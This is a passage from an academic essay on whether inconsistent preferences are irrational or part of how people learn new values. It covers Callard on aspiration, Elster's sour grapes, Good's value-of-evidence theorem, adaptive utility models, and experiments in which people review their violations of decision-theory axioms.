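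March called this the competency trap. He added that people tend to drop what they fail at before they know much about it, though those who persist may only waste more money. The trap is a good argument for sometimes doing what one currently likes less, but it doesn't show that inconsistency is necessary. Ines's preferences are consistent throughout, and she could escape by planning ahead if she suspected that the cello had more potential. Formal models address the separate question of whether a consistent agent could always plan its way to new values. Plott could also accept the whole example, since the cello's potential is a fact for Ines to discover.

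### The music student's reasons

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard tries to explain how it could be rational to act for a value one doesn't yet have. She defines aspiration as the rational process by which people work to care about something new. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls the two students in her main example Brad and Jane. Brad takes a music class for the grade and would be happy to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music.

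Jane doesn't love music yet. She has to force herself through symphonies, promises herself chocolate if she listens a little longer, and can't explain to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class. Her reason for listening is therefore hard to state. She can't say that she listens because music is valuable in itself without claiming a love of music that she doesn't have, but the grade isn't her only reason, as it is for Brad.

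Callard answers that Jane acts on a *proleptic* reason, meaning one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully grasp. Part of the reason appeals to the person she is now, such as the grade or the chocolate, and part reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard argues that Jane's present desire for music doesn't fully explain what she does. A weak desire would explain why she listens until she has satisfied it, but not why she tries to make it stronger.

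*Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) argues that internalism, a common theory of reasons, leaves out the reasons of aspirants, people who are learning to value something new. Internalists hold that a person's reasons are those she could reach by reasoning correctly from her present desires. Callard replies that learning to value something is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. She doesn't count every change of values as aspiration. Someone who goes to medical school for a secure career may end up caring deeply about patients, but she was pursuing a value she already held.

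Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason, and he gives a strong example from his own life, in which his reasons for running changed but were always ordinary. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it. He kept going because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. Running then became easier, and he discovered new things in it, such as the sense of control over his own tiredness. Eventually he loved running for its own sake.

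He also thinks Callard exaggerates how little Jane knows. She can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she would like to understand why. Most people know no more than that about many of their goals. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, makes the related criticism that Callard's aspirants never seem to *want* what they are pursuing. If Jane partly grasps what is good in music, that can already attract her. Wolfson cites the philosopher Myles Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, on which practice is itself a way of finding out what is good. A person fully learns that skiing is enjoyable by skiing and coming to enjoy it.

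These critics are probably right that ordinary reasons can start a person off and keep her going. Their account is still compatible with the most important point here, that Katsafanas could not have listed at the outset the reasons he ended up with. But it also suggests that he didn't need to be inconsistent. Jane may have a complete and transitive ranking on every day of the course. She would rather watch television than listen to Brahms, and would rather become someone with the opposite preference than stay as she is. These preferences can be consistent because they are about different things.

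An observer who pooled Jane's choices over the whole course would still find them inconsistent, as with Fay's restaurants. Aspiration is therefore a good reason not to treat all such patterns as error, but a weaker reason to think that the inconsistency helps her learn.

### Years of relapse

Rajagopalan uses Callard's idea to fill what she sees as a gap in economics. Economists usually model people before or after a struggle, and rarely during it. In her example, Susan means to diet but eats a cookie. An economist who infers preferences from choices would conclude that she preferred the cookie. This groups her with people who love cookies and don't want to resist them, and with people who aren't sure whether they like cookies. A behavioural economist would recognise her struggle but would usually attribute it to weak willpower, as with the smoker.

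Rajagopalan draws on Callard to explain why Susan can't simply weigh the pleasure of the cookie against her health. Each way of seeing her situation blocks out the other. When Susan thinks as a dieter, the pleasure of the cookie hardly counts as a reason, and when she thinks "but the cookie is so tasty", her health hardly counts. Callard believes that people resolve such conflicts by aspiring, that is, gradually becoming someone who sees things in one of the two ways. But as Wolfson notes, Callard concedes that she hasn't explained how a person comes to take one side rather than the other.

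Harder cases last for years. Some people diet and break their diets for most of their adult lives, and some people addicted to heroin relapse and return to treatment many times. Rajagopalan argues that an outsider can often judge the beginning and the end of such a process but not the middle. A person who goes back to treatment after a fifth relapse may be failing, or may be partway to becoming someone who doesn't want the drug. Rajagopalan quotes the economist James Buchanan, who thought that a smoker can imagine himself with different preferences and grow into them by binding himself to a rule. "Man wants liberty to become the man he wants to become", Buchanan wrote, adding that nobody knows in advance which man that will be.

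Her caution about outsiders is reasonable, but it makes her view vulnerable to Fumagalli's complaint about testing. She suggests checking whether a dieter is getting closer to her goal, but adds that even a dieter who makes no progress might have been in worse health without trying. That claim is compatible with any record of relapse. Comparing people who keep trying with similar people who have given up would be more useful, although the result would apply more to the average dieter than to Susan.

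### When is a change of values learning?

When someone's values change after a period of inconsistency, she may have learned something, or she may have drifted, given in to pressure, or fooled herself. Defenders of the learning view need a way to tell these cases apart, because without one they would have to count every change as progress.

Self-deception is the hardest of these to recognise in oneself. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox a standard example in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and returned to the topic in later work such as *Explaining Social Behavior*. People often stop wanting what they can't have, without noticing that this is why they stopped. Elster contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's own character, as Jane does.

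A change in someone's values could count as learning by three obvious standards, depending on whether she endorses it afterwards, whether better information produced it, or whether she would have accepted the process that led to it. Four cases show how these standards differ.

| Change | Endorsed afterwards? | From better information? | Process acceptable to her beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane comes to love music | Yes | Yes, but only listening could provide it | Yes |
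| The fox stops wanting the grapes | Yes | No | No |
| A sect wears down a recruit until she shares its values | Yes | No | No |
| A child whose parents force her to practise comes to love the piano | Yes | Yes, but only playing could provide it | No |

**Later endorsement** is the simplest standard for judging a change of values, but it works badly. A person whose values have changed thoroughly enough will nearly always endorse the change, because she judges it by her new values. The fox in the fable is content without the grapes, and the recruit is grateful to the sect. Asking people beforehand has the opposite bias, since they would judge the change by the values they are about to lose.

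Which values a person endorses can also depend on *when* they are asked. Callard's first example of an aspirant is Alcibiades, the Athenian politician in Plato's *Symposium*. In Socrates' company he is ashamed of his life and agrees that he should change it, but he goes back to his old ways as soon as he leaves. Wolfson doubts that he is pursuing philosophy rather than Socrates. On either reading, what he endorses on any one evening would not settle which of his values are the improvement.

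The **better information** criterion excludes the fox, who has learned nothing new about the grapes. The philosopher Michael Smith developed a similar theory in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In that theory, a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she were fully informed and her desires were coherent. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he rejects the book's account of how reason can criticise a person's most basic desires and looks for a better one based on what it is to be an agent.

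One difficulty is that information can change a person's desires without giving her a reason to change them. Someone who watches a detailed film about digestion may lose her appetite, but she hasn't learned that dinner is worthless. Someone who takes heroin to find out what it is like gains real knowledge, and may then want more for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. To exclude such cases, we have to say which effects of information are the right ones, and that was the original question.

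Callard's work also suggests that Jane can't get the relevant information in advance, because she would have to appreciate music to have it. Wolfson warns that a value someone spends years pursuing may turn out to be an illusion. If Jane has worked hard enough to appreciate music, she may not be able to tell whether the value she sees in it is real.

**A process the person would accept** seems the most promising of the three. It rules out the sect's methods and also sour grapes, because the fox's change of heart depends on his not seeing its cause. It would also rule out an AI system that shifted its users' tastes without their knowledge. But the child at the piano would not have accepted the process that gave her something she now loves. March thought coercion of this sort can help people develop goals of their own. Yet a parent who says "she'll thank me later" relies on later endorsement,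 which the sect could cite too.

A person can also accept every step and still end up with values shaped by someone else's mistake. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel analyse how a rational consumer adjusts when a good is overpriced and her tastes can change. If she expects concert tickets to stay too expensive, it makes sense for her to cultivate a taste for something cheaper. Unlike the fox, she does this knowingly. But her new taste still depends on a wrong price, and her falling demand may then make it look as if few people ever wanted concerts.

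March's proposals are hard to judge by this standard. Hugo could openly agree to a few months of hypocrisy, and Gita to a summer-long experiment. It is less clear that someone could knowingly agree to forget inconvenient facts or rewrite her past, since both work better when she doesn't notice she is doing them.

Elster also proposed checking what happens when the pressure goes away. If the fox finds a ladder and at once wants the grapes again, he was only adapting to what he could get. If a villager who has lived in a city moves home and still prefers the city, experience has probably taught her something. The test is helpful because it relies on behaviour rather than people's opinions of themselves. It goes wrong when a change lasts for bad reasons, since the recruit may keep the sect's values long after she leaves. It also goes wrong when a good change needs upkeep, since Jane's ear for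 Brahms may fade if she stops listening.

Requiring acceptance of the process and applying Elster's check would rule out most clear cases of manipulation and sour grapes, but neither test shows that the new values are better than the old ones. To claim that, a defender of the learning view has to say something about what is worth valuing, much as Gustafsson had to say which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about.

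## Whether a consistent agent could learn the same things

A defender of the defect view can accept that people's choices often conflict while they discover tastes, test goals and acquire values, but deny that the conflict helps them learn. A learner has to be uncertain about what she values, but she can be uncertain without being inconsistent. If this reply is right, inconsistency is a side effect of learning and not one of its causes, as defenders of the learning view believe it to be.

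### Trying a new dish

Suppose Karim has ten days left in an office where he always eats the same lunch, which is worth 5 to him. The canteen adds a new dish. He thinks it is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8, and eating it once will tell him which. If he never tries it, he gets 50 over the ten days. If he tries it on the first day, he can expect only 4 that day, but afterwards he can eat whichever dish he likes better. That will be worth 8 a day if the new dish is good and 5 if it isn't, or 6.5 on average. In total he can expect

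4 + 9 × 6.5 = 62.5.

So he should try the dish, although he expects to enjoy that lunch less than his usual one. It would be worth trying even with two days left (10.5 against 10), but not on his last day.

If the new dish turns out to be worth 0, Karim goes back to the old one on the second day. Someone who recorded only his lunches would see him choose the new dish over the old and then the old over the new. But he always preferred the same plan, which was to try the new dish once and then eat the better one. March advised people to act before they have a good reason, but Karim has a good reason from the start and still gets much of the benefit that March hoped for.

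The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a consistent agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Hosiasson published another forerunner in 1931.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out Good's proof. Let e stand for a possible result of an experiment, and U(A | e) for the expected utility of act A once the agent knows that result. Then

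value of deciding now = max over A of Σ P(e)·U(A | e),

value of finding out first = Σ P(e)·max over A of U(A | e).

The two lines differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Someone who decides now has to pick one act for all possible results, while someone who waits can pick the best act for each result. She can still pick the same act every time, so waiting is at least as good on average, and it is better if some result would change her choice. If the canteen gave Karim a free sample, deciding after it would be worth 6.5 a day, compared with 5 for deciding without it.

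Skyrms makes the proof's conditions explicit. One is that the experiment must not change what it measures. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match he has to keep dry, to check that it is dry. Another is that the agent must be certain that she will learn correctly from the result and choose accordingly. Good's theorem gives someone no reason to try heroin to find out what it is like, because both conditions may fail. The drug can change what she wants, and she may not trust the choices she would make afterwards.

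Skyrms shows that the result still holds without outside evidence, when someone merely thinks about a question and perhaps has a moment of insight. She only needs to trust her later opinion in advance. For example, supposing that she will end up 70% confident of something, she must be 70% confident of it now. Someone who expects to think clearly would trust her later opinion in this way, but someone who expects a sect to wear her down would not.

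This is a strong reply to the learning view. It accounts for tasting, experimenting and some kinds of deliberation, and explains why people should sometimes do what they currently like less, without requiring anyone to hold conflicting preferences.

### Not knowing one's own utility

Karim doesn't know how much he will enjoy a dish. A person may also not know how much enjoyment matters to her compared with other things. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed treating both kinds of uncertainty in the same way. In *Adaptive Utility* (1987), they point out that standard theory allows people to revise their probabilities when they get new information, but not their utilities. A person who does revise her utilities can make a series of choices that fits no fixed utility function. To allow for this, they put an unknown quantity into the utility function and let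 the person learn about it by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence.

Suppose Marta values a job at

(1 − θ) × pay + θ × free time,

and isn't sure whether θ, the weight she gives to free time, is 0.2 or 0.6. She thinks the two are equally likely. Job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for free time, and job B scores 4 and 7.

| | If θ = 0.2 | If θ = 0.6 | Average at first | Average after a year in job A |
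|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Job B | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

She takes job A and finds that she badly misses her evenings. She had thought this 90% likely if θ was 0.6 and 10% likely if it was 0.2, so she is now 90% confident that it is 0.6. Job B is now the better choice, so she switches to it. At each moment she had a complete and transitive ranking of the jobs.

In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe trying different goods as an investment in learning one's own preferences. The more goods someone tries early on, the sooner she learns what she likes. Houlding wrote in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility* (2008) that few people had developed the idea since. In *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (2011), Houlding and Coolen introduced "trial aversion", a counterpart of risk aversion for people whose preferences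 are uncertain.

Cyert and DeGroot cite the Allais choices as something a fixed utility function can't explain. But uncertainty about one's utility doesn't explain them either if someone makes both choices at one sitting and learns nothing in between. Suppose she thinks her utility function is equally likely to be u₁ or u₂. She should then value each prize at ½u₁ + ½u₂, which is itself an ordinary utility function, so her choices should still satisfy independence. Adaptive utility explains why preferences change over time, but not why they conflict at a single moment.

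The model also assumes that θ has a value before Marta starts looking for it. Her year in job A reveals how much free time matters to her, but the model doesn't let her *decide* how much it should matter, which is the kind of decision the smoker faced.

### Drawing finer distinctions

People can also learn about their values by noticing differences between options they used to lump together. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, proved that under certain assumptions a person should expect to gain by doing this before she acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange they have found. At first each sees two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. After some thought they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits them both.

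To put numbers on the arborist's side of this, suppose he values dividing the orange at 5 and fighting at 4. He suspects that the parts may matter differently to him. He thinks there is a 50% chance that each part will turn out to be worth 5, and a 50% chance that one will be worth 9 and the other 1. If he divides the orange without thinking, and is equally likely to get either part, he can expect 5. If he thinks first and can then choose his part, he can expect

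½ × 5 + ½ × 9 = 7.

In general, reflection splits an act A into two versions, with utilities u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that A would have taken the first form. London and Mohseni assume that

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂],

where E means the average over everything the person thinks reflection might reveal. They call this the refinement reflection principle. It rules out expecting that an option will look better, or worse, after more thought, because anyone who expected that should already have changed her valuation. They also assume that she thinks u₁ and u₂ might differ, and for the basic theorem that reflection costs nothing.

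The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ. So E[max(u₁, u₂)] is greater than U(A), and the expected gain is strictly positive. Good's theorem is weaker because free evidence may leave the agent's choice unchanged, whereas reflection here gives her an extra choice between two versions of what she was going to do anyway.

When reflection does have a cost, and each round has a smaller expected gain than the one before, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If three rounds would bring 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and each costs 1, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 2.5. Rizzo and Whitman used the cost of checking preferences as an argument against the standard theory. This result makes their point exact within a theory of consistent choice.

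Reflection may also dissolve a conflict between two values. Suppose a man's friend asks what he thinks of her bad novel. Telling her the truth would be unkind, praising the novel would be dishonest, and he can't say how to trade off honesty against kindness. If he considers different ways of telling the truth, he may find one that is also kinder than praise, such as going through the manuscript with her. He can then choose it without weighing the two values. London and Mohseni show that there is some chance of finding such an option unless he has effectively ruled it out in advance. They recommend treating a conflict as an occasion to reflect before acting.

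The theorem supports revising one's values but not being inconsistent. The man who can't weigh honesty against kindness has incomplete preferences, not inconsistent ones, and the arborist's preferences are consistent before and after he thinks. The advice still sounds like the learning view, and so does the accompanying recommendation to treat one's utility function as provisional, as March treated goals.

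The theorem has limits even as an account of revision. Part of the gain disappears if a person can put off the finer choice. An arborist who agreed to divide the orange and only then thought about the parts could still ask for the seeds. The theorem also guarantees only the gain a person *expects*. If she consistently undervalues things she has yet to appreciate, without knowing it, she may badly misjudge whether to reflect. London and Mohseni also set aside experiences that transform what someone cares about, so the theorem doesn't cover Callard's music student.

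### What a consistent agent has to foresee

Marta's model contains only pay and free time. Suppose that what she really misses is the sense that her work helps anyone. She is unhappy in job A and concludes that free time matters more to her than she thought. She moves to job B and is unhappy there too. Bayes's rule can shift her confidence from one value of θ to the other, but it can't raise her confidence in a possibility she left out, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. She could have consistent preferences and still change jobs for years without learning what she misses.

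Defenders of the learning view can generalise from her case. A consistent learner has to decide in advance what she might come to value and how she would respond to every experience, which people acquiring a new value usually can't do.

The obvious remedy is to reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of". London and Mohseni allow a catch-all option that stands for every act the agent hasn't yet considered. Their agent doesn't need to know which distinctions she will draw, only how valuable the results are likely to be. This is a fair answer to the objection that she must foresee everything. But with a catch-all, Marta would know only that something may be missing, not what it is, and she would still need a reason to start looking now instead of five years from now.

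Some agents learn without listing the possibilities. In *Case Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options and starts out knowing nothing about their payoffs. It relies on its past cases and on an aspiration level, a standard for what counts as good enough, which it adjusts over time. If that standard is realistic but ambitious, in the long run the agent chooses only options with the highest expected utility. So an agent doesn't need detailed foresight to find out which option is best. However, this result assumes that the options already have payoffs to discover, and someone forming a new value can't assume that.

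The learning view is stronger when it rests on the idea that a clash between judgements works as a warning. Suppose Nadia compares flats two at a time, using two methods: imagining a week in each flat, and listing the good and bad points. Each method picks the flat that would really suit her 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 64% of comparisons, both are wrong in 4%, and they clash in the other 32%. If she visits the flats again whenever the methods clash, and a second visit always settles the question, she will be wrong only 4% of the time, compared with 20% if she used either method alone.

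Someone who used only the list would never see such a clash, and would be wrong 20% of the time. She could also make second visits, but with no clashes to guide her, she would have to choose the cases at random. To cut her mistakes to 4%, she would need to revisit 80% of cases, compared with Nadia's 32%.

A pattern of clashes can also show that a person's whole model of herself is wrong. If Nadia believed that each method was 99% reliable, she would expect about two clashes in a hundred comparisons. On her assumptions, the chance of at least six clashes in her first twenty comparisons is about two in a million. If that happens, either the methods are much less reliable than she thought or they aren't measuring the same thing. Perhaps her lists reflect which flat would impress her friends. She then has reason to rethink what she wants from a flat before moving into one.

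These benefits depend on the methods making different mistakes. If Nadia forgets about noise at night both when she writes her lists and when she imagines the flats, the methods will agree on the wrong flat, and she will be more confident in it because they agree.

Defenders of the defect view can accept nearly all of this. They can treat the two methods as instruments whose verdicts are evidence *about* Nadia's preferences. A consistent agent with two instruments would also investigate when they disagreed, and in the meantime she would combine the readings into one ranking, so no dealer could exploit her. On this view, the learning comes from a clash between judgements, which doesn't require inconsistent preferences.

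This seems right when there is already a fact about which flat would suit Nadia. But a consistent agent needs to know that the two methods address the same question, and roughly how reliable each one is. The students in the gambling experiments probably had no idea that their prices would disagree with their choices. And if someone hasn't yet decided what matters to her, her conflicting verdicts may be all the preferences she has, with nothing behind them for the methods to measure.

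The learning view is therefore only a claim about people with limited foresight. They form many comparisons separately and can't check them all against each other, so some will conflict. These conflicts can show them which comparisons to re-examine, but a mind that combined everything it knew as it went along wouldn't need the conflicts.

### Learning from an uneven past

Learning can itself produce inconsistent choices. Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, propose a model of someone who doesn't store a utility for each option. He remembers which options were acceptable in which contexts, and judges a new menu by the contexts it brings to mind. The desirability of option x is

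R(x) = Σ P(acceptable | x, c)·P(x | c)·P(c | menu) / Σ P(x | c)·P(c | menu),

where c runs over the contexts he remembers. This is an average of how acceptable x was in each context, with more weight on contexts that resemble the present one and in which x was likely to be available.

Their main example is a well-known thought experiment. A diner offered salmon or steak chooses salmon. Then the waiter mentions that there are also frog legs, and he switches to steak. Unlike Morgenbesser with his pie, this diner has a sensible reason. A restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, who won't ruin a steak. Suppose that in cheap restaurants he has found salmon acceptable 70% of the time and steak 30%, and the other way round in good ones. At first he assumes that this restaurant is cheap, so salmon wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If the frog legs lower his probability that it is cheap to a quarter,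 salmon gets

0.7 × ¼ + 0.3 × ¾ = 0.4,

and steak gets 0.6.

No fixed ranking of salmon and steak fits both choices. But a consistent agent could make both choices if steak from a good chef counts as a different outcome from steak from a bad one. Like Sen's guest, who learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine, the diner uses the extra option as evidence and has no conflict to resolve.

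Uneven experience has a less obvious effect. Srivastava and Schrater prove that their model behaves like an ordinary ranking if three conditions hold. The person's preference between two options must be the same in every context that includes both, and his preferences must be transitive across contexts. He must also have met each option without the other equally often, which seldom happens in real life.

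Suppose Leo has often been to concert halls offering jazz or folk, where he found jazz acceptable 60% of the time and folk 40%. He has also been to festivals offering jazz or opera, where he found jazz acceptable only 10% of the time, because he wanted the opera. Now he sees a programme with all three, which reminds him equally of both settings. Averaging across the two settings gives jazz 35%. He has never had to choose between folk and opera, so folk stays at 40%. He therefore ranks folk above jazz, although he preferred jazz when those were the only two options.

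This inconsistency comes from reasonable learning, but Leo would be better off without it. With a fuller history, he might not have reversed the two. *Rational inference of relative preferences*, by Srivastava and Schrater, required the third condition to hold only in the limit in the first version of the model. Srivastava and Schrater noted that exact agreement with a fixed utility function would take infinite data. They also conceded that their agents, like Marta, can only assign probabilities to a fixed set of hypotheses.

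Some experiments fit the model. In one, people paid much more to avoid a medium electric shock when the other shocks were weak than when they were strong. In another, researchers found three colours of sticker that children liked equally and three colours of sweet that monkeys liked equally. After choosing green over red, for example, the children and monkeys tended to choose blue over red. Srivastava and Schrater explain that rejecting red had made it less desirable.

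However, slight but fixed preferences would also produce the result of the sticker experiment. If a child liked green a little more than red all along, three rankings are possible: green, red, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, green, red. Blue beats red in two of the three. So finding that most children pick blue over red isn't enough to show that choosing changed what they wanted.

Srivastava and Schrater's model predicts that the diner will return to salmon the next time he sees only salmon and steak, and switch again when frog legs reappear. Under Plott's theory of discovered preferences, people have stable preferences that larger menus gradually reveal, so the reversal should happen once and then stop. Srivastava and Schrater cite studies in which researchers produced such reversals repeatedly. If they are right, this counts against Plott's theory. It is also awkward for anyone who thinks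 inconsistency leads people to revise what they want, because the diner could keep switching for the rest of his life.

The model has other limits. It assumes that people estimate probabilities accurately, and it doesn't explain the Allais choices or impatience. It also describes how preferences form but not when they improve, because it treats every past choice as evidence of what is acceptable. Under the model, someone who first went along with a sect under pressure would become more likely to do so again, just as if she had chosen freely.

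### Three agents and what they would do

The arguments so far suggest three kinds of agent that would behave differently in experiments. The *noisy chooser* has a fixed utility function and departs from it at random, as in the noise model. The *consistent learner* is uncertain about her utilities and always has one ranking based on what she knows. The *reconciler* forms her comparisons separately and revises them when she notices that they conflict.

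| | Noisy chooser | Consistent learner | Reconciler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Random, equally common in both directions | None at one sitting, but possible in choices pooled over time | Systematic, often in one direction |
| Effect of experience | Perhaps fewer slips, but the same ranking | Her ranking changes when she learns something | Cycles remain until experience brings the clashing comparisons together |
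| Response to being shown a conflict | Corrects the slip, usually towards her normal choice | No change, unless it reminds her of something relevant | Thinks again and may revise either preference |
| Does the change last? | Slips return at the old rate | Yes, until new evidence arrives | Yes, and it extends to related choices |

The prediction about the noisy chooser's cycles follows from the formula for the noise model. The odds that she picks A over B are e^(β(u(A) − u(B))). Multiplying these by the odds for B over C and for C over A gives e⁰ = 1, because the utility gaps add up to zero. A cycle in one direction is therefore exactly as likely as a cycle in the other. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and β set to 1, each direction has a probability of about 6.4%. Their combined probability is at most 25%, which occurs when she is indifferent among all three options. A large excess of cycles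 in one direction would count against this model, even if cycles were rare.

Practice might make her more careful. If β rose from 1 to 3, her choices would form a cycle less than 0.5% of the time, but her favourite option would stay the same. An experimenter who shows her a conflict is in effect asking her to choose again, and she will usually pick the option she chose most often before. If nobody prompts her the next month, she will make mistakes as often as before.

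A consistent learner's choices can form a cycle if she makes them at different times. She might choose A over B on Monday and B over C on Tuesday, then try C, love it, and choose it over A on Wednesday. If an experimenter asked all three questions again on Wednesday evening, her answers would no longer form a cycle. Showing her Monday's answer would give her no reason to change her mind, because it tells her nothing about the options, although she might if it reminded her of something she had forgotten.

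Her changes should also be hard to predict. Karim's estimate of the new dish is 4, the average of the 0 and 8 he might find. If his expectations are accurate, people like him will raise their estimates about as much as they lower them. A steady drift in one direction would suggest that their expectations were wrong from the start, or that something other than learning was changing their preferences.

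The reconciler's cycles tend to run in one direction because each comparison has its own source. The shopper with the Christmas ornaments looked at a different ball in each pair, and she would probably do the same tomorrow. Trying more ornaments one at a time wouldn't necessarily help, since she could learn a lot about each box without ever putting her three comparisons side by side. Once someone puts them side by side, how often she made each choice in the past is a poor guide to which preference she will give up, because she may now consider something she left out of all three.

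If Nadia has really revised what she wants, the change should also affect choices that nobody showed her. She might discover from one clash between her answers that she had been ignoring noise. She should then rank other flats differently, including ones she saw months ago, and keep doing so after the experimenter has gone. Someone who only wanted to look consistent would correct the answers on the sheet and change nothing else.

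A consistent learner with two instruments would respond to a clash much as the reconciler does, so that response alone can't distinguish them. The difference would have to appear earlier, when the consistent learner combines her two readings before choosing. She would therefore show no cycle in her preferences at a single sitting, while the reconciler would have one to resolve.

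## Whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes

One way to find out how people see their inconsistencies is to point them out and ask what they want to do about them. Someone who changes her choices to fit the axiom she broke is treating those choices as a mistake, which supports the defect view, while keeping them and rejecting the axiom weakens it. Savage changed one of his answers to Allais, but he was defending his own axiom. Researchers have run this test on other people since the 1960s, with conflicting results.

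### Arguing with people

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes an early experiment on this question, which Kenneth MacCrimmon ran with business executives in the 1960s. The executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and then discussed the principles with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. Most of their choices followed the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. But some executives may have deferred to an expert out of politeness, and later researchers left out the discussion.

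In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people two problems with imaginary money: an Allais problem and one of a type devised by Daniel Ellsberg, in which some of the odds are unknown. Everyone then read an argument against their own answer to the Allais problem and answered both problems again. Most people violated expected utility theory in both problems, and few changed their answers. In another experiment, Slovic and Tversky showed people arguments for and against the theory's independence axiom. They rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, although most of them followed it in the Allais problem.

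*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) discusses two larger follow-ups. One of them, an experiment at the University of Osnabrück, repeated the Allais part with 147 people and real money. People who had broken independence read Savage's reasoning, and people who had followed it read Allais's. Of the 60 who had broken it, 32 switched to following it, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to breaking it, which left 61 violators.

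The kind of violation did change. At first, people who broke the axiom were about as likely to make the opposite choices to those Allais had defended as to make his. Afterwards, 50 made his choices and only 11 made the opposite ones, which hardly anyone would defend. People seem to have corrected violations they could see no reason for and kept, or even adopted, those that came with a reason. But each argument persuaded more than a third of its readers, so a person's answer after reading one is weak evidence of what she wanted before.

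### Asking people which rules they want

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, without presenting any arguments. Any later conflict was therefore between a person's choice and a rule she had selected for herself.

The experimenters explained each rule with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles, with prizes of up to $30. For transitivity, participants learned that if they picked blue over green and green over red, the rule would pick blue over red for them. They could accept the rule or choose between blue and red themselves. Their earnings depended on one decision drawn at random from the whole experiment, so they had a reason to refuse any rule that might give them a gamble they didn't want.

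Besides transitivity and independence, there were four other axioms:

- **Irrelevant alternatives:** someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B.
- **Dominance:** if one gamble gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, she picks it.
- **Branch independence:** if two gambles have a part in common, replacing that part with another common part doesn't change her choice.
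- **Repetition:** she makes the same choice every time.

Each axiom had a control rule that required the opposite. The control for transitivity, for example, chose red over blue for someone who had picked blue over green and green over red. Anyone who accepted rules just to please the experimenters or save effort should have accepted these too. But people accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time.

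They then answered 33 questions about actual gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked questions that were likely to produce violations. Accepting an axiom didn't make people more likely to follow it. They broke the axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and the ones they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each person every conflict between a rule she had accepted and the gambles she had chosen. She could change the gambles, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. In 468 conflicts with the axioms, people changed their gambles to fit the axiom 47% of the time, dropped the axiom without changing their gambles 13% of the time, and left everything as it was 37% of the time.

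| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the gambles | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

When people resolved a conflict between an axiom and their choices by changing one or the other, they kept the axiom 79% of the time. When the conflict was with a control rule, they kept the rule only 36% of the time. This result supports Savage's position, and it is probably the best single piece of experimental evidence for the defect view.

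The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on which questions Nielsen and Rehbeck asked. Dominance accounts for two-fifths of the conflicts, and if all six axioms counted equally, the figure would be 57%. People accepted dominance more often than any other axiom (90%), yet they changed their gambles to fit it least often. Hardly anyone wants the worse of two gambles, so many people probably didn't see how the axiom applied to their choices. Some may also have been tired. In a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, people left 33% of the earliest conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. Leaving a conflict unresolved is therefore poor evidence that someone rejects an axiom.

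Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, which covered only independence and its control rule. This time people were no more willing to change their gambles to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite (31% in both cases). The participants also took a cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their gambles about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If people violated independence because they didn't think hard enough, we would expect the more reflective people to side with the axiom more often than the less reflective.

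### Simple axioms and difficult ones

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the original laboratory data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had treated every conflict as a separate piece of evidence, although one person could have as many as 22 of them. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and compared each axiom with its own control rule. They confirmed that people want to follow the axioms but still break them. However, people changed their gambles significantly more often for the axiom than for its control with only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

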